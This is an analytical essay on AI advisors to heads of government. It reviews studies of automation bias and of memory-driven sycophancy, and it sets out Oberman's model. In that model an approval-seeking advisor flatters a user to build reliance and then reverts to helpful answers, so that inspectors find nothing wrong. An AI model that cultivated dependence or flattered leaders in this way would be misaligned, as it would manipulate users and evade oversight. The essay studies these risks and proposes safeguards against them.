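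Other findings fit an early rise in reliance better than a gradual one. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), an AI that flattered its users narrowed the gap between how inclined they were to ask AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. The shift came early and persisted. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who used generative AI more often in daily life also relied more on its advice in the laboratory. Use may build reliance, or people inclined to rely on AI may use it more.

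### Officers, officials and experts

None of these participants was a senior decision-maker. The closest group so far is future army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

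On the easier pictures, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, raises the estimates to about 8% and 18%. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the advisor had been extensively tested, which is sensible. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisors.

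That is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think training may explain it, though their experiment can't show this. But both groups failed to act on correct advice in roughly 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates aversion to the AI, because the measure doesn't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets in their early twenties sorting aircraft silhouettes are also rather different from a defence minister weighing a procurement plan.

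Civil servants may also be fairly resistant to automation bias. An experiment with 1,345 of them found none, but it took place shortly after a scandal over public authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm, which had presumably made participants wary.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, time pressure increased the influence of AI advice and professional experience reduced it. Leaders tend to have a lot of both, so it is hard to guess whether they would do better or worse than other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a recommendation is also more work for a leader than signing it, because it usually means commissioning another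 paper.

Good advisors can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Oberman's model

All these experiments hold the advisor's behaviour fixed and observe the person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an advisor whose messages change how much the person relies on it. Oberman, of McGill University, disputes an old idea in AI safety, that an AI which can only talk is safe because people are free to ignore it. He argues that people have this freedom in a single exchange, but their habit of following advice changes gradually over a whole relationship. His example is a driver who checks a phone's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later follows them turn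 by turn and could not find the way alone.

The model runs in rounds. In each round the advisor sends a message and the person acts. With probability $\varepsilon_t$, the influence coefficient, the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. If $T_0$ stands for how events unfold under the person's own choices and $D_t$ for how they unfold when the person obeys the message, the next state of affairs is a draw from a mixture:

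$$x_{t+1} \sim (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0 + \varepsilon_t\,D_t$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the advisor has no effect, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it acts through the person as if through a pair of hands. Reliance itself then changes from round to round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. The factor $(1-\varepsilon_t)$ is the room left for growth, so the same kind of message adds less as reliance rises. If every message builds reliance at the same rate, $\varepsilon$ settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. For example, if $\eta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the person ends up following half the advice. If reliance never fades ($\delta = 0$), they end up following all of it.

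### Answering or cultivating

In each round the advisor can either *answer*, giving the most helpful reply it can ($\eta = 0$), or *cultivate*, sending something engaging or flattering that is slightly less useful but builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval. Cultivating loses $c$ of approval at once because the reply is worse, but it gains approval later because a person who already defers to the advisor second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. Oberman sets this later bonus at $\alpha\varepsilon$ and regards sycophancy, which real models already show, as the visible form of the incentive to cultivate.

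The choice therefore depends on how much later approval counts. Let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's. One cultivating message, sent when reliance is zero, raises reliance by $\eta$. The extra approval in all later rounds is worth

$$\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

at the time of sending. Setting this equal to the cost $c$ and solving for $\gamma$ gives the patience threshold:

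$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

An advisor with $\gamma$ at or below $\gamma^*$ earns the most approval by always answering, and any reliance fades. Above the threshold, cultivating pays when reliance is low. Oberman proves that if reliance never fades ($\delta = 0$), the best policy is to cultivate in an unbroken run at the start and then answer for ever. The run ends when reliance reaches

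$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}$$

because the room left for growth is then too small to repay the cost. If reliance does fade, the advisor may have to keep topping it up.

"Best" here means only "earning the most approval". Training that rewards approval can favour the same pattern of replies even if the advisor neither wants influence nor has a plan.

One of Oberman's examples uses $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, which gives a $\gamma^*$ of about 0.909. Sending a cultivating message loses 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Those additions are worth a total of 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.90$, too little to make up for the loss, but 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.95$, nearly twice the loss.

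An advisor with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore starts to cultivate reliance and stops once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.47. Starting from $\varepsilon = 0$, this takes 64 rounds, or about three months for a minister who consults it once every working day. By then she follows almost half of its advice automatically. The advisor has gone back to giving its most helpful answers, so an inspector who looked only at its current replies would find nothing wrong. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cultivation would last 229 rounds and raise $\varepsilon$ to about 0.90.

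### Why a check at launch fails

Suppose the minister's office tests the advisor before she starts using it. She ignores nearly everything it recommends, so her reliance is close to zero. The office certifies that no single message can shift her behaviour by more than her reliance at the time. The certificate will always be true, but it sets no fixed limit on the advisor's influence, because the limit rises with her reliance.

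Oberman also proves that a cleverer calculation from the same starting measurement would not help. For any starting level below 1 and any limit short of total loss, a sufficiently patient advisor will eventually cause a loss above that limit. Two ministers with identical scores on launch day can therefore have very different outcomes, depending on how long the relationship lasts and how much weight the advisor's reward gives to its future.

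In these results, "loss" means the drop in what a person can guarantee for themselves, whatever the advisor recommends. In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and a harmful advisor always recommends the easy one. The person can then guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round, or about 0.53 when reliance is 0.47. The guarantee would fall by the same amount with an advisor that always recommended the hard task and did no damage, because the person would still depend on the advisor continuing to do so.

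The remedy is for the minister's office to measure her reliance every few months instead of testing the software once. Screening the advisor's messages one at a time is not enough, because a message can increase her reliance even when it recommends what she already planned to do.

### What a cap limits

A cap is a limit on $\varepsilon$ that the conversations cannot raise. An office could enforce one by lottery. If a private secretary picks three of every ten decisions at random for the minister to make without the AI advisor, the minister's reliance cannot exceed 70%, even if she follows its advice on all the rest. Reserving whole categories of decisions, such as appointments or the use of force, is simpler and protects the decisions that matter most. But it allows complete reliance everywhere else, so it is not quite the cap in the model.

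With a ceiling of $\bar\varepsilon$, the control that the person can lose from any point onwards is at most

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is less reassuring than it looks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most that anyone could achieve over the whole future is worth 10. A cap of 5% limits the loss to 5, so half of everything is still at risk. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the whole future is worth 20 and the limit for the same cap is also 20, which guarantees nothing. The bound is this weak because one bad decision can spoil everything that comes after it. Where each decision stands alone, as in the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap costs the person at most 5%. Caps should therefore work much better for a minister's routine grant approvals than for her decision to go to war.

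A cap on reliance also leaves an approval-seeking advisor with an incentive to encourage more reliance until it reaches the cap.

Oberman also notes that the people who enforce an institutional cap are users themselves. If the private secretary consults the same AI advisor about which files are too urgent for the lottery, the cap is no longer independent of the relationship it is supposed to limit.

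### What a reset removes

A periodic reset returns reliance to a low level, which leaves the advisor less time to recover what it loses by cultivating reliance. In the worked example with $\gamma = 0.95$, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session brings in 0.097 of extra approval before the reset, just under the 0.1 the advisor loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the message brings in 0.102, so cultivation becomes worthwhile. These session lengths follow from invented inputs and are not a guide for scheduling real resets, but some such threshold exists whenever the assumptions hold.

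Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, and this is where the model fits an office least well. The reset has to return the minister's habit of deferring to zero, and erasing the advisor's notes about her does not do that. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, even people whose AI started afresh every day became more receptive to advice.

A break from the advisor seems more promising than a wipe. In Oberman's model, reliance fades between sessions, at rate $\delta$, when nothing renews it. If it faded by 5% a day, which is a guess, two weeks without the advisor would roughly halve it. A minister could take such a break every summer. If she found it unbearable, her office would have evidence that she relies heavily on the advisor and is possibly attached to it.

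A reset also does not address reliance that builds up within a session, or trust that a user already has on arrival. If the minister's reliance drops back only to 0.4 after each break, 15 rounds of cultivation at $\eta = 0.01$ can raise it to about 0.48.

### Decisions already taken

Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects of past advice. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and an inescapable bad one. Under a cap of 5%, an advisor that always pushes towards the bad state has a 5% chance of succeeding in each round. After 50 rounds, there is only an 8% chance that the world is still in the good state. Resets fail in the same way, because each session gives the advisor another chance to push the world into the bad state.

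Closing the last factory that can make a certain vaccine does almost irreversible harm. A minister who later doubts her AI advisor can limit its influence the same afternoon, but the factory's skilled staff will have left. Oberman concludes that caps and resets should be in place from the first day. An office can also list the decisions that would be hard to reverse and make those without the advisor. It can set review dates for the others so that fewer become permanent by default.

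### Writing down one's own view first

The easiest safeguard is for the leader to write down a provisional decision before reading the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on people who use AI to make decisions, reports that deciding first reduces overreliance. Explanations from the AI can increase overreliance unless checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

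The practice also lets an office tell which decisions the advice changed. Two lines in a notebook before each consultation would be enough. After a year, the office could see whether the advice was reversing a growing share of decisions, and on which subjects.

Recording your own view before seeing the AI's advice is not a strong defence by itself. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. When they had recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price had also recorded a private estimate beforehand, and ChatGPT still moved them in the wrong direction. The participants whom consistently wrong assistants persuaded 48% of the time had also recorded their own answers first. Most of the overreliance in these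 experiments comes from people who had already committed to a view. A leader who asks the AI before forming a view may well be worse off than any of them.

The view a leader forms before consulting the advisor also has to be the leader's own. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* cites experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI's biases when they later made judgements without it. After several years with one advisor, a minister's unaided judgement might reflect much of the advisor's thinking.

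### How far the model applies to leaders

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature, and it omits several things that matter for leaders.

The model's most important omission is that people can reason about the advice they receive. In the model, a person either obeys a message or ignores it, but a real driver who is told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. A good minister uses advice in this way, and Ulf Kristersson's question about whether to think the complete opposite is an attempt to do so. Oberman shows that a person who can use the content of the messages like this can guarantee at least as much as the model allows. The model therefore overstates the loss for leaders who argue with their advisors, and is most accurate for those who sign without reading.

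The quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance in the model either, because only cultivation does. Oberman chose this because he wants guarantees that hold however bad the advice is. But Jones and colleagues found that people soon stop following a bad advisor when they learn the right answers, so the model suits decisions with slow or ambiguous results better than those with quick, clear ones. They also found that reliance starts high, which is a problem for examples that start it at zero. If a minister follows more than 47% of the advice in her first week, the advisor in the worked example has nothing to gain by cultivating, yet her overreliance may already be serious.

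This incentive exists only if the advisor has been optimised for approval over a long period. Training that rewards each reply separately gives an advisor no incentive to sacrifice approval now for approval next month. A provider could create the incentive indirectly, for instance by choosing between versions of a model based on how many customers renewed their subscriptions. Whether any leader's advisor has gone through such a process is unknown.

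Nobody has measured $\alpha$, $c$, $\eta$, $\delta$ or $\gamma$ for a single leader, and the results are sensitive to them. Oberman's formulas give the following for an advisor with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a user who starts with no reliance:

| Change to the worked example | Patience threshold $\gamma^*$ | What earns the most approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | Cultivate for 64 rounds, until reliance is about 0.47 |
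| Reliance fades by 5% per round | 0.952 | Always answer |
| Cultivating costs twice as much approval | 0.952 | Always answer |
| Each message builds reliance ten times faster | 0.5 | Cultivate for 28 rounds, until reliance is about 0.95 |

In the model, the problem disappears completely if there is a modest amount of forgetting, or if the user is twice as annoyed by flattery. It gets far worse if the user is easier to win over. The model is good evidence that launch tests and memory limits serve different purposes, but it can't be used to estimate how much danger a particular prime minister is in.

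The model also leaves out loss of skill. Its baseline is what the person could do alone on the first day, and it holds that ability constant. In reality the ability may decline through disuse, even if no one cultivates the person's reliance. Oberman acknowledges that a reset would not restore it and that a cap, as the model defines it, would not prevent the loss. Reserving some decisions for the leader's unaided judgement might work better in practice than in the model, because the leader would keep using the skill.

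### What resets cost

A reset deletes useful knowledge along with the habit. An advisor that has forgotten why the cabinet rejected a pension reform in March may recommend it again in June, and the minister will spend her time explaining the rejection instead of making decisions. Continuity was one of the better reasons for having a long-serving advisor. Resets also have some benefits, such as deleting notes that have gone out of date, as the transport minister's note about bus subsidies may have.

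On present evidence, frequent full wipes of the advisor's memory don't seem worthwhile. They have certain drawbacks and may do little to reduce reliance, which comes mostly from the leader's habits. Akbulut and colleagues found no sign that memory made people accept more bad suggestions within five days.

An office can, however, keep some of the advisor's records and delete others. The reasons for past decisions can stay in the ministry's files, where the advisor can find them and officials can read and correct them. The office could delete notes on the minister's tastes, moods and sore points every few months without losing much that the government needs, because those notes help the advisor to please her more than to inform her.

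## Flattery from an advisor that remembers

An AI advisor's notes on a minister's tastes and sore points may do little to increase her reliance on it, but they can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising someone when the facts warrant correction or doubt. In Oberman's model, sycophancy is one way to build reliance. It also does harm when reliance stays the same, because a leader who asks whether a plan will work needs an answer based on the plan's merits.

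*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, want or believe about themselves when the situation calls for pushing back. If a minister's flood-defence plan is sound, an advisor is right to say so, even if the minister is pleased to hear it. Saying the same about a plan with a gap in its budget would be sycophantic.

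Flattery is harder to identify when the advisor is adapting to a decision-maker's values. A minister who opposes nuclear power on principle can reasonably expect a list of options that leaves it out. But an advisor that also exaggerates the cost of nuclear power because she opposes it is distorting the facts to suit her values.

Softening a true warning is probably the hardest case, because tact is part of good advice. "This bridge may well fail within ten years, and I know you have just cut the repair budget" is tactful. "Some engineers have raised questions about the bridge's long-term condition" is also polite and contains nothing false, but a minister who reads it won't close the bridge. A reasonable test is whether the softened warning leaves her with the same estimate of the danger as a blunt one would.

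Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means protecting the user's self-image, for example by telling a minister that she handled a row with a colleague well when she didn't. Perspective sycophancy means explaining the world from the user's viewpoint. An advisor might stress the cost to drivers when a minister dislikes congestion charges, and cleaner air when a minister likes them. Every sentence in both answers could be true. Jain and colleagues accept that how much perspective sycophancy is too much is partly a value judgement.

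### What two weeks of conversation did

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice, with and without each student's conversations, on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 sampled answers.

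Each model answered with the full conversations in view and, separately, with only a short memory profile that software had distilled from them:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
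| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user roughly 75% of the time, up from about 30%. Oddly, the short profile had a larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. If so, a leader's office can address the problem, because the operator writes the standing instructions.

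Two of the models explained policies on ten American political topics, such as abortion and taxes, as a test of perspective sycophancy. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could work out the student's politics. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model understood those politics very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all.

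A model may have learned a prime minister's politics in training, from thousands of speeches and news articles. If it knows who is asking, it might therefore mirror the prime minister's views even with its memory switched off. This is an inference, but if it is right, deleting the model's notes would protect an obscure official from flattery better than a famous one.

### A larger test

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message pressed a model to accept a doubtful claim, for instance by appealing to the user's authority or distress. They sent the messages to 14 models, adding different kinds of text before each message. A one-paragraph profile of the message's invented sender, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference.

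All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the memory settings.

The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. With 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding in between (a token is a word or part of one), agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added text. This separation is hardly a safeguard, though, because memory software is designed to retrieve relevant notes for the model.

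Two other results are relevant to leaders. The profile raised agreement by almost exactly the same amount for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones, so the models did not generally become more careful when more depended on the answer. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that treated the matter as settled, compared with 14.0% of those that invited criticism.

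An automated grader produced all these figures. Three of the researchers checked it by labelling 299 answers by hand and discussing their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 answers (92%), and it matched expert judgements on 92.9% of 99 further examples. In all 24 mismatches with the researchers, it had flagged an answer that the majority considered acceptable, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat too high. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy. Invented people also state their preferences more plainly than real ones, which probably inflates the effect of the profiles.

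The same study casts doubt on a popular explanation of sycophancy, that human raters like flattery and models learn it from training on their ratings. In three large sets of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right.

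Automated judges may be another source of flattery. When the researchers asked an AI to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained on them scored about six points higher on inappropriate agreement than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. But it suggests how a provider could accidentally train a model to flatter, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

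### How a belief becomes a note

Memory software can also save a user's mistake without the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception to an AI assistant. They fed the conversations to three commercial memory systems and tested whether models would adopt the user's error. When GPT-5.2 could see the whole conversation, it abandoned a correct answer to a moral question for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time. When it had notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems, instead, it did so 41.2% of the time. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

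The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. Suppose the transport minister says in January that the rail upgrade will pay for itself in five years, and the advisor explains why it won't. The software may save only "Believes the rail upgrade will pay for itself in five years". In June, the advisor would then have a record of the minister's belief but not of the argument against it.

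The rate with Mem0 dropped from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction during the conversation. Memory also helped when the user was right, often changing a model's wrong answer to the correct one. A leader with good judgement might therefore benefit from an advisor that leans towards her recorded views, although it would be repeating her judgement rather than checking it.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, added memory to six models and found several kinds of over-agreement. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini's score on false facts fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory method. Its score on moral and social dilemmas, where a model fails by always taking the user's side, fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. Its score for not confirming past events that never happened fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. If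 a minister begins a question with "as you advised in March", the system could confirm advice it never gave.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model and was the most easily swayed in Meta's test, so these drops are probably near the worst case. Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to software that retrieves notes even when they are irrelevant. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length.

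The main evidence on the other side comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They compared answers from nine models with and without a description of the user's circumstances and personality. On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. With the description, the models were gentler but more likely to question the user's account. In debates, by contrast, the personalised answers were more open to the user's opinion.

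Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference, with models challenging people they advise and accommodating people they treat as peers. If they are right, an AI advisor should challenge a leader, as long as it doesn't start treating the leader as a peer after three years of friendly conversation. When they tested models on conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, personalisation did not change how the models assigned blame. They gave the models no instructions on using the user descriptions, which fits the suspicion that telling a model to personalise causes much of the harm. Their profiles also described what users were like but not what users had said they believed, whereas a leader's profile would contain plenty of both.

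### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed one of their own quarrels with a chatbot over eight turns. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined being in the conflict. Their sense of being right rose by 62% and 43%, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. Participants still trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again.

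Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and receives only confirming evidence, becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. The rule in question is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

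where $H$ is the belief and $E$ the new evidence. Suppose a minister is 60% sure that her plan will work, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Her advisor offers three separate points in its favour, and she takes each to be twice as likely to turn up if the plan is good. Her odds rise to $1.5\times2\times2\times2=12$ to 1, or about 92%. But if the advisor would have found three such points for any plan she liked, each was equally likely either way. The last fraction is then 1, and she should have stayed at 60%.

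People may partly discount an AI advisor's flattery without being told to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

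The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, and more confident on all kinds of questions. A version told to flatter more brought people together less, but still did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users allow for the usual amount of flattery and learn from the information that remains, so only unexpected flattery misleads them.

The two sets of results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering advisor could easily be better than no advice and worse than candid advice. Since heads of government already have officials to advise them, the comparison with candid advice is usually the one that matters.

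People may also be poor at noticing when they are being flattered. Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they concluded that people prefer sycophantic AI and don't notice its sycophancy. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Only chatbots instructed to flatter or challenge people did, and only sometimes.

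### From students to a prime minister

Researchers have not tested an advisor whose profile records years of a leader's preferences. Applying these experiments to such a leader requires several inferences, some better supported than others.

Experiments have shown that stored notes can make a model more agreeable, though the size of the effect ranges from nothing to enormous. The claim that four years of notes would have more effect than two weeks of notes is an inference. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to bring stronger mirroring. But the software gives the model only the notes it selects, so the amount the model receives may hardly grow. Those notes would be more relevant, because software with 40 notes on railways can pick the three closest to today's question.

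The claim that leaders ask questions in the way that draws the most agreement is also an inference. A minister who wants help defending an announced policy sounds a lot like the users in Meta's test who treated the matter as settled, but a minister who is still choosing between options does not.

Even if users allow for the usual amount of flattery, a slow increase could mislead them. A leader who learned in the first month how much to discount the advisor's praise might still apply the same discount in the third year, when the advisor has a far more detailed profile of the leader on which to base its flattery. This is speculative, since Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had no memory of its users.

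The weakest step in the argument is from flattering answers to worse decisions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments judged private quarrels, whereas a prime minister's policies face an opposition whose job is to attack them. But a leader who feels surer of being right may listen less to the opposition. On this evidence, the most likely harm is that leaders change their minds less often than they should, which would be hard for outsiders to notice.

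### Human courtiers flatter too

Leaders have always had flatterers, and sentence for sentence, an AI's flattery seems no more effective than a person's. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies labeled "human" or "AI", and the flattery worked equally well under both labels.

They also report that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. But those humans were mostly strangers on the internet, who had nothing to gain from the person they were advising. The result therefore doesn't show that AI flatters more than courtiers do, and an ambitious deputy minister might well flatter more than any chatbot.

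More importantly, leaders expect courtiers to want something, whereas an AI advisor has no career to advance and can easily look objective. Flattery had a stronger effect on study participants when they saw the source of a reply as more objective. A sole AI advisor also lacks the rivals who would gladly point out a courtier's mistakes.

An AI flatterer is safer than a human one in one respect, because a leader's office can test the AI with its memory of the leader removed. Machiavelli thought that a prince's only defence against flatterers was to let people see that the truth would not offend him. Meta's results on users who invite criticism suggest that this also works on language models, and a leader can do it in one sentence.

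### Leaving the profile out

The simplest design change is to withhold the leader's stored profile when the leader asks for judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that memory systems restrict, rewrite or exclude profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement. *PersistBench* (2026) tested removing the profile entirely on five models, and sycophancy fell substantially in all of them. About 30% of the answers still failed, but the automated judge had access to the stored beliefs even when the model didn't, so it may have counted some answers that matched those beliefs by chance as flattery.

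Removing notes can make the advice worse, because some of them are facts that the decision depends on. The transport minister's public promise not to delay the rail upgrade is a constraint, and advice that doesn't account for it may be useless. Her preference for a single recommendation is safe to use for formatting. The advisor should be testing her belief that the upgrade will pay for itself, so that note should stay out. Sorting notes this way by hand takes time, and software that does it automatically will make mistakes.

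An office can avoid some of the sorting by asking each important question twice, once with the profile and once without. If the recommendations match, the profile probably didn't drive the advice. If they differ, an official can check whether a relevant fact in the profile or flattery explains the difference. Each version needs a few runs because answers vary by chance. This test detects only flattery that comes from memory, so a model that flatters everyone will pass it.

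Better notes help too. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, measuring sycophancy on the moral questions and, separately, how well the system recalled facts from long conversations:

| Change | Sycophantic answers | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain opinions or errors | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
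| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not harm recall, so memory does not have to cause this much sycophancy. But Bensal and colleagues doubt that it would hold up over long histories, because their version could not reconcile old summaries with new information. That is a serious drawback for an advisor meant to serve for years. Hu and colleagues had less success with fixes that filter or compress notes after retrieval. The fixes that most reduced the misuse of memory often made the models worse at using it properly.

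Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their stored profile and marking which notes influenced each answer. A line at the foot of the transport minister's page could say, "This answer used your refusal to cut bus subsidies in the spring." She could read it in two seconds and say whether the refusal still stands.

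## Emotional dependence on an advisor

Emotional dependence on an AI advisor is a need for its company or approval that makes it painful to go without the advisor or disagree with it. A leader who discounts every compliment from the advisor can still struggle to get through a bad week without it. A leader who uses the advisor daily, enjoys it and follows most of its advice may not be emotionally dependent on it.

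One way to tell emotional dependence from similar states is to imagine the advisor going offline for two weeks:

| State | What it consists of | Two weeks without the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Decisions follow the advice | Decisions take longer or come out differently |
| Habit | Opening the advisor without thinking about it | A few days of reaching for it, then nothing |
| Liking | Enjoying the conversations | Mild regret |
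| Trust in a confidant | Expecting candour and discretion | The leader confides in someone else, or waits |
| Emotional dependence | Needing its company or approval | Distress, and efforts to get it back |

Emotional dependence is hard to distinguish from trust, because losing a trusted friend hurts even someone who doesn't depend on them. But people who merely trust a confidant can contradict them without dreading the consequences, and can turn to someone else if necessary.

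Emotional dependence on an AI advisor is different from reliance on its advice, and a decision-maker can have either without the other. Suppose a finance minister follows his AI advisor in 85 of every 100 decisions. When the contract lapses, he asks his officials for longer briefings, and a month later he hardly remembers the advisor. His prime minister follows her own advisor in only 5 of every 100 decisions and thinks its economics is poor, but she talks to it until two in the morning before every difficult vote. When it goes down during a hostage crisis, she keeps her security chiefs waiting until it comes back.

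In Oberman's model of reliance, the prime minister's influence coefficient would be about 0.05. An office that measured only how often she follows advice would conclude that she was safe.

Researchers measure emotional dependence in roughly this way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) used a 1-to-5 scale for how distressed people feel when separated from a chatbot and how much they think they need it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) rated attachment separately from "reliance and dependency". Its dependency scale includes distress when the AI is unavailable, so the prime minister would score on it and the finance minister might not.

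### Whether high office raises the risk

Arguments that leaders are especially at risk usually start from loneliness. In a 2024 Fortune article, Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, says her executive team waits for her to leave a meeting so they can discuss it without her. Senior executives interviewed for *A pathway to greater meaning in life and well-being for senior executives* gave similar accounts, saying that some problems were too confidential to share and that being close to subordinates would have made it harder to discipline or dismiss them.

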